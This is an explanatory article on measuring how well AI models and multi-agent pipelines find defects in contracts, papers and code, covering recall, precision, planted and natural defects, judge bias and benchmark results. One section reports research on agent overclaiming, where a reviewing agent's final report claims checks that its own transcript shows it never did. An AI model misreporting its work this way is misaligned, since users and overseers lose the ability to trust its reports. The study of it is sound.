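# How well AI reviewers find defects in documents, alone and in pipelines, and whether their reports of completed checks can be trusted

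## What an AI review pipeline is and how its errors are counted

AI review means using a language model to find what is wrong in a document, a set of files or another system's work. People use it on contracts, scientific papers, technical specifications and computer code. In the simplest version, one model reads the text and lists the problems. Developers also join several model calls into a pipeline, where some calls read the text, others check or merge findings, and the last one writes the report that a person receives. Many of these calls go to agents, which are models that use tools to open files, search and run commands over many steps.

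### One contract, three kinds of defect

Two clauses many pages apart in a long contract can conflict even though nothing is wrong with either one by itself. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted such a conflict in a test contract. One section set a 200% cap on the supplier's indemnity, which is its agreement to cover certain losses of the customer, and another made an uncapped exception for data breaches. The cap therefore wouldn't protect the supplier in what may be the most expensive case.

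To catch this, a reviewer has to read both clauses and remember the cap when it reaches the exception, or go back and look for it. It has to work out that a data breach falls under both. It should also look for a third clause that reconciles them, because a cap that expressly excepts data breaches is ordinary drafting, not a defect. Then it has to report the conflict in words that let a lawyer find both sections. A remark that the cap looks low, or that the data-breach clause is broad, doesn't identify the conflict.

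A cross-section defect is a contradiction between two distant passages, each acceptable on its own. A local defect is one that a reader can recognise from the passage that contains it, such as a fee table whose rows add up to $90,000 but whose printed total is $95,000.

A deletion defect arises when someone removes a thing the document needs. Strike out the sentence that sets the notice period for termination, and what remains may be a tidy, grammatical contract with no wrong words to point at. Only a reader who expects a notice period will see that there is none. (Deletions can leave loose ends. If another clause still refers to "the notice period in section 9", a reviewer can find the gap by following the reference.)

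### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a contract has ten known defects. A reviewer returns twelve findings, and seven of them each identify a different one of those defects. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of the known defects that the reviewer reports, which is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real defects, which is 7 out of 12, or about 58%. The reviewer missed three defects and raised five false alarms, which are reports of defects that are not there.

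Recall depends on the number of distinct defects found. If two of the seven correct findings described the same defect, recall would drop to 60%, although all seven would still be correct. Anyone who scores a long report therefore has to match findings to defects before counting.

Precision also depends on how many defects there are to find. If the same reviewer checks ten contracts with one defect each, and still has 70% recall and five false alarms per contract, it reports seven real defects and fifty false ones. Its precision is then about 12%, even though the reviewer hasn't changed. So precision measured on a document full of errors is a poor guide to precision on a nearly sound one.

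For this reason testers also measure false alarms on a clean control, a version of the test document without the planted defects (errors inserted on purpose). Fukui uses such versions and calls them "catch" documents. Recall can't be calculated for a clean control because the answer key is empty, so testers measure how often the reviewer reports a defect anyway. The control may still contain unnoticed mistakes by the original author, and if a reviewer finds one, testers may count it as a false alarm.

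### Four ways to arrange the readers

A single model can read a whole document. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for reviewing scientific papers, and its baseline is a single prompt that asks the model to go through the whole paper and return every issue it finds. This approach is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, which has to hold the model's own working as well as the document. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking hard mathematics takes so much working text that one call can run out of room. When the single reader is an agent with a folder of files, it has access to the whole folder but sees only the files it opens.

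In a partitioned review, each worker agent gets only some of the sections, and a later step merges the results. Fukui's experiment has five workers with fixed, non-overlapping assignments. For a document of eight sections, these might be sections 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6 and 7–8. No worker gets any hint that the others exist. If the cap is in section 3 and the exception is in section 7, one worker sees a sensible cap, another sees a sensible exception, and neither has a reason to mention its clause. The merging step works from their reviews, so it may never compare the two clauses.

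Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), built by Jayaram and Tyler's group, also splits a paper, but it gives each reviewing agent the full paper along with its segment. A "segmenter" agent sorts the pages into themes such as theory or experiments, which can overlap, and allots more computing to the harder ones. A synthesis agent then combines the reports, removes duplicates and runs web searches to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist. The open-source tool "coarse", which Nguyen and colleagues tested, runs one agent per section in parallel and adds an agent with an overview of the whole paper. An editorial pass then filters the comments. "Multi-agent review" covers all of these designs, so a buyer can learn very little from the label without a list of which agent received which text.

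In a chain, each stage works on the output of the previous one, and the builder decides what other information later stages receive. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain built for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its five reviewing stages examine a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage receives the paper and the prompts and results of all earlier stages. Two stages can run code to test a calculation, and the significance stage can search the web. The system then drafts a review, criticises the draft for unsupported claims and revises it.

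OpenAIReview, another open-source tool in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, passes on less. It goes through a paper one passage at a time, and each call gets the passage, its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions, equations, assumptions and claims so far. A separate call updates the summary after each passage. With the licence, such a chain could detect the conflict at section 7 only if the summary still included the cap from section 3. A chain can pass on even less by dropping the source text after the first stage, and then no later stage can recover what an earlier one left out.

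Several models can also read the same text in parallel. Each model receives both clauses but none of the other models' findings. Someone then has to choose a rule for combining the findings. Keeping every finding retains all the correct ones, but also all the false alarms. Keeping only findings that two or more models report reduces false alarms, but discards any real defect that only one model found.

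Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues illustrate the cost of keeping everything with a made-up case, in which one model runs repeatedly on the same paper. Each run lists ten possible issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten runs a person has about a hundred issues to sift for one expected critical error. (If the runs are independent, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the hundred contain no critical error at all.)

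Real products mix these arrangements. Anthropic's Code Review, for example, has several agents examine the same code change and its surrounding code. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, each agent looks for a different class of issue, and a verification step then checks the candidate issues against the code's actual behavior.

### What the reviewer read, noticed, reported and claimed

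An integrated report is the single report that a pipeline composes from what several agents return. Fukui observes that it reads as though one competent reader had held the entire document in view. If the integrated report on the licence does not mention the cap, it may be that no agent opened the file with the data-breach section, that an agent read both clauses but did not connect them, or that a worker wrote the conflict down and the merging step dropped it. The user gets the same report in each case, but the failures need different fixes. Making sure the agents open every file, for example, does not stop the merging step from losing findings.

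Reading is the easiest of these to establish, because agents leave a transcript of their tool calls and the results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts to study agents that review folders of files. It counts text as read when a tool call brings that text into the agent's context, for instance when the agent opens a file or a search returns a line from it. Coverage is the part of the assigned material that the agent read in this sense.

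The threshold for counting material as seen matters a good deal. Smyth and colleagues count a file as "touched" once an agent has seen a single line that occurs in no other file, which they acknowledge is lenient. They are stricter about planted defects, and require the agent to have seen every line a reader needs to identify the defect.

They also pool what the main agent read with what its subagents read, the helpers it gives parts of the job to. That is a fair way to check whether any agent opened a file, but it can't establish that any one agent could compare two files. In a partitioned review of the licence, the team's coverage could be 100% even if no agent ever had both the cap and the exception in its context.

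Logs don't record whether a model noticed a problem, but testers can infer that it did if it writes the problem down somewhere other than the report, in working notes or in answer to a side question. Fukui asked every agent side questions at two fixed points in each run, kept the answers separate from the task output and compared them with the integrated report. An answer that describes the contradiction is good evidence that the model had identified it by then, but an answer that omits it is much weaker evidence that the model had not. The question might also prompt a thought the agent would not otherwise have had, so any claim that a model noticed a problem is always partly an inference.

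Testers compare the reviewer's written findings with the answer key. Smyth and colleagues give credit for a paraphrase if a reader would recognise the same underlying problem in it.

A reviewer's report can also be wrong about the work the reviewer did. "I checked all eight sections and found no inconsistencies" makes one claim about the contract and another about the work. If the agent opened only half of a contract that happens to be consistent, its verdict is right by luck, but its account of the work is false. A reader can detect the false account from the transcript without settling whether the contract is sound. Smyth and colleagues call it overclaiming when an agent's final response asserts work that its own record contradicts. An agent that writes "I did not open the schedules" has also done an incomplete review, but the user knows where to look next.

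### Where AI review is in use

AAAI gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference. The reviewing season ran from August to November 2025. Biswas and colleagues put the cost at under a dollar per paper and the time for the whole batch at under a day. The papers also received human reviews. When it announced the pilot, AAAI (2025) promised that the models would not give numerical ratings, make accept-or-reject decisions or replace any human reviewers.

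Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an AI code review tool that the company runs on nearly every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) from its own engineers. Customers typically pay $15 to $25 per review. A human still decides whether to approve the change.

Some use of AI in reviewing is less open. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A text classifier had labelled 21% of those reviews as AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues list the conference among those that let reviewers write with language models, but Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues say the same reviews violated its policies.

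Other programmes give the AI's comments only to authors, before they submit. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that Google's tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, before the deadline for ICML, another large machine-learning conference. ICLR offered its authors an updated version from 11 to 18 September 2026. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues announced it in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*. They warned that the model may flag correct statements as errors and miss actual flaws, and left authors to verify what it reports.

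## Planted defects, natural defects and what a test can show

Measuring recall requires an answer key, but nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in an ordinary contract or paper. To get a key, testers can plant mistakes themselves or collect documents whose mistakes came to light later. Natural defects are errors that an author made unknowingly and that a correction, a withdrawal or expert judgment later established.

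### Planting a defect

The slowest method is to have an expert make each edit. For *SciReview*, a benchmark (a standard test set) of research write-ups, a domain expert inserts a few errors into an expert-written text and records why each one is wrong. The rules bar trivial lookup mistakes and unsupported falsehoods. This produces plausible errors and an answer key that explains them. But expert time is expensive, and the errors an expert thinks people make may differ from the ones they actually make.

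A language model can produce edits in bulk. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, first had GPT-4.1 rewrite random passages of AI conference papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. Some edits changed a claim in the abstract and others a minor implementation detail, and these shouldn't count equally. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro map each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a graph, and placed contradictions at increasing distances from the main claims. They produced 1,164 altered versions of 257 papers, with one contradiction in each version.

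Checking every edit at that scale is a lot of work. Even the 100 errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), spread over ten papers, were not all checked by hand. They went through spot checks and several rounds of revision.

Planted edits need checking because some turn out not to be errors. The safest edits can be proved wrong from the rest of the document. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of an abstract in which "a 2.25× speed-up" becomes 2.5×, while the results still report 2.25×. Another of its edits turns "performs comparably to prior methods" into "consistently surpasses all prior methods". If the method does win every comparison in the paper, the edited claim is stronger but still true.

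*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, lists a benchmark in which 57 of 58 sampled errors were valid. In an audit discussed in the later section on splitting a document among agents, only 33 of 40 were valid. If those 40 were the answer key, a reviewer that reported every real error and nothing else would score 82.5%, and a worse reviewer could get credit for false alarms that match the seven invalid errors.

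Deletions are the easiest edits to make but probably the hardest to validate. Someone has to confirm that the document needed the missing sentence, since a notice period cut from the termination clause may still appear in a general clause on notices. They also have to check for leftover references to the deleted text. Scores can also mislead, because a reviewer that ends every report with a stock list of things contracts often lack will get credit for some deletions it didn't notice. The tester can detect this only by running the same reviewer on the clean control.

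### Collecting natural defects

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 papers containing 91 errors. They started with a dataset of papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv and with PubPeer, a site where readers comment anonymously on published work. They used a model to select comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper and could be checked without outside material. They also limited the set to recent papers, to reduce the chance that the models being tested had been trained on them. That left 273 candidates. They kept a paper only if its authors had acknowledged the error and human annotators confirmed that it was still visible in the archived file.

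Son and colleagues ran ten models eight times each. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came next with 10.1% recall. The overall recall for o3 averages over very different tasks. The model found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in at least one of four runs, but none of the duplicated figures. Duplicated figures make up 27 of the 91 errors, even after Son and colleagues removed some.

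The precision figure needs more care because SPOT counts every finding outside its key as false, and the key lists about one error per paper. Experts who checked some of the models' extra findings found one real error missing from the key, a surface area in the wrong unit. But in *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that a model had flagged in 60 published AI papers, more than four per paper, though many were minor. A reviewer that correctly reports minor mistakes would still have low precision on SPOT.

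Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used withdrawn papers on a larger scale. They began with 6,018 papers in a category for critical errors. Many of the withdrawal notices gave little detail about the mistakes, so they had a model pick out the 2,190 that specified the error. They then removed by hand the cases the model had misjudged, repeat versions of the same paper, papers not in English, notices that looked like a template, and errors that nobody could detect from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the code. This left 1,225 papers, and they tested models on 245 of them.

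Each model could list up to five problems per paper. o3 identified the error the author had reported in 48.2% of papers when it read the PDF and in 50.6% when it read the LaTeX source. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it in 39.2% from the PDF. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 11.0%, mostly because it reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers. o3 scored less than half as well on SPOT, but the two results are hard to compare. Half of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics, where o3 also did well on SPOT, and the two studies used different methods to match the models' findings to the known errors.

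Other sources of natural defects have other biases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers whose authors corrected an error in a later version. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses inconsistencies that human referees had pointed out. It uses only rejected or withdrawn submissions without an author reply, because authors who reply usually fix the problem. The 18,009 reviews yielded 384 inconsistencies.

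Natural defects are errors people really made, so their realism isn't in doubt. But the answer key can include only those somebody has already noticed, so it leaves out the unnoticed errors that a buyer of AI review would most like to hear about.

The models in SPOT and the withdrawn-paper study date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones do better. In 2026 Jayaram and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 29 equation and proof errors from 26 of the SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and Google's PAT pipeline, running on the same model, found 89.7%. Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the "original" best of 21.1%, but warn that their grader was more generous than SPOT's. The 21.1% is also o3's recall on the whole of SPOT, including errors in figures, and o3 already did much better than that on equations and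 proofs. The rise from 21% to 55% therefore overstates the progress. The rise from 55% to 90% is more reliable, because the same grader scored both and a human checked every grade, although the counts are small (16 errors against 26).

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five 2026 models on flawed benchmark tasks in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* Each task consists of instructions, reference code and scoring scripts. Experts had revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks, and Tu's team split the revisions into 24 separate issues. Together, the five models exactly matched 20 of these (83.3%). Current models therefore find many natural defects of some kinds.

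### From planted recall to natural recall

Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of the defects planted in a set of contracts. To conclude that it will find about 70% of the natural defects in similar contracts, a buyer needs three premises:

1. A natural defect of a given type is as hard to find as a planted one of that type.
2. The planted defects have the same mix of types as the natural ones.
3. The edit leaves no trace that gives the planted defect away.

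A trace is one way planted defects can be easier to find, but testers can check for it separately. If all three conditions hold, the two recall figures should differ only by chance.

Planted and natural errors are probably not equally hard to find. Teo and colleagues ran one review system on both kinds. It caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims, counting a contradiction as caught if at least one of four reviews identified it. In the withdrawn papers from Zhang and Abernethy's set, it caught 16.1% of the natural errors when the match had to be exact and 26.1% when a similar complaint was enough. Difficulty may not explain the whole drop, because the planted errors were in machine-learning papers, for which the system was designed, while the withdrawn papers are mostly mathematics and physics. Contradictions of main claims were also the easiest planted errors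 to catch, and detection fell as the contradictions moved further from the main claims.

There is a general reason to expect a gap in the same direction. The author has already missed a published paper's natural defects when rereading it, and referees often have too, whereas nobody has had a chance to catch the planted ones.

The mix of defect types can by itself change a reviewer's recall. A reviewer that finds 80% of arithmetic slips and 20% of missing clauses has 50% recall on a test with equal numbers of each, but 26% on contracts where missing clauses make up 90% of the defects. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested three single-model reviewers on 45 false citations planted in astrophysics papers and 45 in machine-learning papers. Together they found 16.7% of the first set and 47.4% of the second. The sets differed in the share of errors that a well-read person could reject without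 opening the cited paper. Adjusting the machine-learning set to the astrophysics mix lowered its recall to 39.6%, so the mix explains about a quarter of the gap. The reviewers also did better in machine learning within every group of errors, so matching the mix is worth doing but doesn't make a score from one field valid in another.

Testers rarely know how common each type of error is in real documents. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests weighting results by how often each type occurs in a random sample of papers, but someone must first find the errors in that sample.

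Planting a defect can leave traces that give it away. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their contradictions, and the readers judged that 34% didn't follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Selch and colleagues complain more broadly that artificial errors are often obvious. A reviewer might notice that a sentence fits badly without understanding the contradiction. A system with web access could also compare the paper with the version without the defect, which may be online.

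Most of this suggests that recall on planted defects overstates recall on natural ones, which makes a bad result more informative than a good one. A reviewer that misses a planted contradiction when the edit is noticeable is unlikely to do better on subtler ones. A score of 70% on planted defects is weak evidence that the reviewer would find 70% of natural ones. Recall on natural defects could also be higher than the planted score, because invalid edits and deliberately obscure ones lower that score.

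### Estimating how many defects remain

Software engineers have used planted defects to estimate how many bugs are left in a program. They generally credit the idea, called error seeding, to Harlan Mills of IBM, who described it in the early 1970s. It assumes that testing finds the same share of natural defects as of planted ones:

natural found ÷ total natural = planted found ÷ planted

Rearranged, this gives

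total natural = natural found × planted ÷ planted found

Suppose a team plants 20 defects in a specification. The reviewer finds 14 of them, along with 21 natural defects that a person confirms. The estimated total is 21 × 20 ÷ 14 = 30 natural defects, which leaves an estimated nine unfound.

Now suppose that natural defects are half as easy to find as planted ones. Recall on them is then 35% instead of 70%, so the total is 21 ÷ 0.35 = 60, and 39 remain instead of nine. The team's counts would be the same in either case. The formula depends on all the premises of the previous argument, and an error in any of them makes the team's estimate of the remaining defects wrong.

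Chance adds more uncertainty, because finding 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall from about 48% to 86% (a 95% interval). Even if planted and natural defects were equally hard to find, the total could plausibly lie between about 25 and 44.

*To Err Is Human* provides figures for a seeding estimate. Its checker found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes and flagged 316 mistakes in the 60 published papers, of which people confirmed 263. If natural mistakes were as easy to find as planted ones, the papers would contain about 438, or seven per paper. If they were half as easy to find, the total would be about 877. Counting all 316 flagged mistakes, including those that people rejected, would raise the first estimate to 527. People therefore need to confirm the flagged mistakes, and this is the step that takes human time.

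### Scoring with a judge that holds the key

Reviewers write in free text, so someone has to decide whether "the induction fails at the first step" describes the same error as "Lemma 4 is false for n = 1". When there are hundreds of reports, the judge is usually another model, which compares an entry from the answer key with one of the reviewer's findings. This is much easier than finding the error, but a judge that has been given the answer can mistake a vague remark for a match.

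Zhang and Abernethy had two models judge every finding. o3 had found the critical error in 80.4% of the papers according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 50.2% when o3 judged the same output. The published figure of 48.2% counts only the papers where both judges agreed that o3 had found the error. In one case, the answer key referred to equation 13 and the reviewer had complained about an equation without a number. Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that they were the same. The ranking of the reviewers changed much less, with o3 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last under either judge, so a lenient judge distorts a claim about absolute recall more than a comparison between reviewers.

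Lenient judging inflates the scores of long reports most. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated findings, and its mistakes are independent, a report with five unrelated findings has a 23% chance of at least one undeserved hit. With twenty such findings, the chance is 64%.

A strict judge can make the opposite error and reject a correct finding, especially when the answer key is vague. One withdrawal notice that Teo and colleagues used says only that Lemma 9 has a flaw. The review had objected that the paper didn't convincingly establish Lemmas 7 and 9, and singled out the algorithm in Lemma 9. Under the exact rule, this counted as a miss. Because the notice doesn't describe the flaw, it's hard to tell whether the review had found it.

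Testers can measure a judge's errors before relying on it. Teo and colleagues asked candidate judges whether reviews of unaltered papers had caught a planted contradiction. The right answer was always "no", and o3 gave it 99.9% of the time. But when their system had caught the contradiction, o3 recognised this only 86.8% of the time. With o3 as the judge, a true recall of 80% would be measured as about 69%.

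Scoring rules that sound mechanical can also mislead. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares two ways of scoring models that look for marked errors, some with access to the source text and some without. When a small language model judged whether each complaint identified the marked passage, access to the source raised recall from 65% to 91%. Under a supposedly strict rule, which gives credit when the quoted text overlaps the marked passage, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. That rule would give full recall to a reviewer that quoted the whole document, and the models without the source had quoted so much text that they hit most of the marked passages.

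### Why repeated runs add so little

A model's output varies from run to run, so testers run it several times on each document. The repeats show how consistent the reviewer is on those defects, but they give very little evidence of how it would do on others, because it will often find the same defects again and will miss some every time.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks the useful size of a sample:

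design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per defect, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results for one defect are. If ρ = 0, each run is as informative as a run on a new defect, and if ρ = 1, every run on a defect gives the same result, so runs after the first add no information.

If a reviewer sees 16 defects 10 times each, the test produces 160 scored rows. Assuming ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 160 rows carry as much information as about 29 independent ones. At 50% recall, the margin of error is then about ±18 percentage points, compared with ±8 if all 160 rows are treated as independent. Increasing the runs to 100 per defect barely helps, because the resulting 1,600 rows carry only as much information as about 32 independent ones. Adding 16 new defects with 10 runs each would double the effective sample size.

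*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* deals with the problem by grouping its results by error, in 145 clusters. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows what can happen to a finding when an analyst does this late. Kwon tested AI code review on eight source files, each with a planted defect, and ran every arrangement three times per file, for 24 runs. There were four arrangements, or arms:

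- one pass by reviewers from two model families, which found the defect in 14 runs;
- two passes, in which each reviewer saw the other's list before the second pass (18 runs);
- two passes with the other's list hidden (22 runs);
- an outside tool called octo (9 runs, though 7 of its 24 runs returned nothing).

Kwon first tested the differences as if the 24 runs were independent, then with the file as the unit of analysis. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two arms were really equal, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as significant.

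| Comparison | Runs that found the defect | p, 24 independent runs | p, 8 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, list hidden, against one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Two passes, list shown, against octo | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| Two passes, list shown, against one pass | 18 and 14 | 0.359 | 0.500 |
| Two passes, list hidden against list shown | 22 and 18 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

The 0.0625 comes from the five files on which the two-pass arm was ahead; the two arms tied on the other three. If the arms were equal, each of the five differences could as easily have gone the other way, so the chance that all five favour the same arm is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Running each file three times added little, because in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and arm the reviewer found the defect either every time or never.

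Both results below 0.05 came from a repaired scorer. Kwon's earlier hand scoring had counted claims in runs with empty output, and Kwon replaced it before producing any of the figures above. The clustering correction raised both results above 0.05. A standard correction for making four comparisons would have done the same by itself, raising both 0.017 and 0.019 to 0.068.

Results also varied widely by chance between runs. The two-pass arms used identical prompts for their first pass, yet one found the defect in 15 runs at that stage and the other in 20. The best two-pass arm finished eight runs ahead of the one-pass arm, but six of those eight were already there before the second pass began. Kwon concludes that eight files are too few to show whether a second pass helps, and estimates that a test would need 12 to 25 files to settle it.

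## What one model finds when it has the whole document

When one model has the whole document, no information can get lost between agents, and a model that misses a contradiction usually had both conflicting passages in its context. Researchers have tested models this way on financial reports, books and scientific papers, mostly with planted defects. GPT-5, which was included in four of the five tests below, scored 9% in one setting and 87% in another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

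### Five tests

Kensho, the AI arm of the financial data company S&P Global, introduced FIND in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025). FIND is a set of 500 documents that financial experts edited to contain an inconsistency. The documents are labour-statistics reports, quarterly company filings, two kinds of bond document and non-fiction books, and half of them are about 60 pages or longer. The experts changed details such as table totals and references to figures, and varied the distance between the conflicting passages. A model may report as many inconsistencies as it finds, but it has to identify the conflicting passages and describe the conflict. Another model then judges whether it found the planted inconsistency. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%.

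Newer models do better. In Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 76% of the inconsistencies, and even the small GPT-5.4 mini found 67%.

The models also kept reporting inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Kensho had experts review a sample of these findings from GPT-5, and they judged more than half to be real inconsistencies in the original documents, or about one per financial document. On 50 computer science papers, the researchers accepted 136 of GPT-5's 196 findings. Most of the errors were small and didn't affect a paper's conclusions. These results show that GPT-5 can find errors that weren't planted for a test, but they don't measure recall.

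Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS* to test models on errors that are both serious and hard to find. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list the main claims of papers accepted by ICML in 2025 and then alter the text so that a claim no longer held. They then told a fresh copy of the same model that the paper contained an error, and discarded the error if the model found it. The final set has 713 altered papers with one error each. The model under test reads the PDF and returns up to ten suspect excerpts, ranked by importance. It gets credit if any of them matches a passage affected by the error. GPT-5 did best, earning credit on 39.1% of the papers.

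*SciReview* also selected for difficulty, although its errors came from domain experts. It used several frontier models to sort them into a baseline tier and a challenging tier. Of three 2026 models, GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, at 62%. No model found every error in more than one write-up.

*Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ScholScan, a benchmark built from 715 papers, with both planted and natural errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted some errors by changing sentences in several parts of an accepted paper, and took others from the public reviews of rejected papers. Some questions pair a paper with one of its sources, to test whether the paper cites it correctly. Ten experts checked the results and discarded 1,700 of 3,500 candidate questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best score, 30.3 out of 100, when reading text extracted from the papers.

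Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built *PaperAudit-Bench* from 220 papers selected for talks at three leading AI conferences. They had several models insert 10 to 20 errors into each paper, and more than ten per paper passed quality control. In a single pass over each of 46 papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors on average.

| Test | Documents | Errors | Task and scoring | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
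| FIND, by Kensho | Financial documents and books, median about 60 pages | Planted by financial experts | Report all inconsistencies; identify the passages and describe the conflict | GPT-5.5, 76% (GPT-5, 64%) |
| FLAWS, by Xi and colleagues | Machine-learning papers | Planted by two models, with the easy ones removed | Return up to ten excerpts; one must match the erroneous text | GPT-5, 39.1% (9.0% with one excerpt) |
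| *SciReview* | Research write-ups | Planted by domain experts, sorted by difficulty | Find the conceptual errors; this score ignores false alarms | GPT-5.4, 62% |
| ScholScan, by Li and colleagues | Scientific papers in 13 fields | Planted by a model or taken from reviews | The question can name the section and kind of error; points for evidence and reasoning, deductions for unrelated errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.3 points from text; GPT-5, 19.2 from page images |
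| PaperAudit-Bench, by Tu and colleagues | AI conference papers | Planted by eight models, over ten per paper | Report all errors in one pass; a judge matches them to the key | GPT-5, 51.4% |

The scores for FLAWS, ScholScan and PaperAudit-Bench come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do better on all three, as they do on FIND, but their gains on FIND don't show how much better.

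### Why the scores differ so much

A model's measured detection rate depends heavily on how many findings it may submit. On FLAWS, GPT-5's first excerpt matched the planted error 9.0% of the time. At least one of its first three excerpts matched 19.2% of the time, one of its first six 30.0%, and one of all ten 39.1%. A person who follows up only the top suggestion would therefore find less than a quarter of the errors counted in the 39.1% figure.

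The number of excerpts allowed also changes the apparent gap between models. With ten allowed, GPT-5 scored 39.1%, almost twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's 19.8%. With three allowed, the scores were 19.2% and 15.7%. Gemini typically stopped after four excerpts and GPT-5 after nine, so much of the difference between them is in how many suspected defects each model reports.

Tu and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested models on single sections of papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 48.0% of the planted errors when it could report only its most confident finding, and 75.4% when it could report any number. Its precision, counting only planted errors as correct, fell from 53.8% to 27.3%. Tests differ in whether they penalize false alarms. In *SciReview*, GPT-5.4's score falls from 62% to 10% under a rule that gives no credit for a run with even one false alarm, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores 45%.

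ScholScan's scoring is the furthest from plain recall. A model gets nothing unless it finds the target error. If it does, its score depends on how well it located the evidence, how much of the expected reasoning it reproduced, and how many unrelated errors it reported. The reasoning part is the squared share of the expected steps, so a model that gets through three steps out of four earns (3/4)² ≈ 0.56. The factor for unrelated errors is

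0.9^min(n, 2) × exp(−0.6 × max(n − 2, 0)^1.5)

where n is the number of unrelated errors. This is 0.81 for two of them, 0.44 for three and 0.04 for five.

Suppose a model lists ten problems in a paper, and the planted error is the seventh. That answer gets full credit on FLAWS but almost none on ScholScan, which penalizes the nine other problems even if some of them are real flaws. A model that scores 30 on ScholScan must therefore have found at least 30% of the target errors, and probably a good deal more.

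FLAWS is also more lenient because a model doesn't have to explain what is wrong. It could quote the right sentence for a bad reason and still get credit, whereas FIND requires a description as well. This difference alone could lead to quite different scores on the same documents with the same errors.

The detection rate also depends on which model planted the errors and whether anyone removed the easy ones. In PaperAudit-Bench, GPT-5 reviewed the same 46 papers with errors planted by eight different models. It found 72.4% of the errors planted by GPT-5, 44.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 37.1% of GLM-4.6's. GPT-5's errors were also the easiest, on average, for the other reviewing models to find, so self-recognition alone doesn't explain GPT-5's higher score on them.

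In FLAWS, however, the errors GPT-5 produced were harder to find than Gemini's. GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own and 44.0% of Gemini's, and the other models showed the same pattern. The filter probably explains the reversal, because it removed about 93% of GPT-5's errors but only about 61% of Gemini's, so the GPT-5 errors that remained were unusually hard to find. Without the filter, the same reviewers would have scored much higher on a test like FLAWS.

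Within FIND, models seem to do worse on longer documents. GPT-5.5 found 92% of the inconsistencies in labour-statistics reports, which are fairly short, and 60% of those in the longer municipal bond disclosures. Kensho reports a negative correlation between length and performance across the set. The types of document also differ in subject and layout, so length may not be the whole cause. Length also doesn't explain the differences between tests, since FIND has long documents and high scores.

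Recall also depends on the prompt. One ScholScan question tells the model to check the Methods section for measurement problems, which is a much bigger hint than most real reviewers get. Even asking for errors instead of a review is a hint. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah on 13 papers, each with one deliberate error. GPT-4 struggled when the prompt asked it to review the paper and did better when the prompt told it to look for errors. A model that receives a contract with the message "please review" will therefore probably have lower recall than in a test whose prompt says that something is wrong.

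### What makes a defect hard to find

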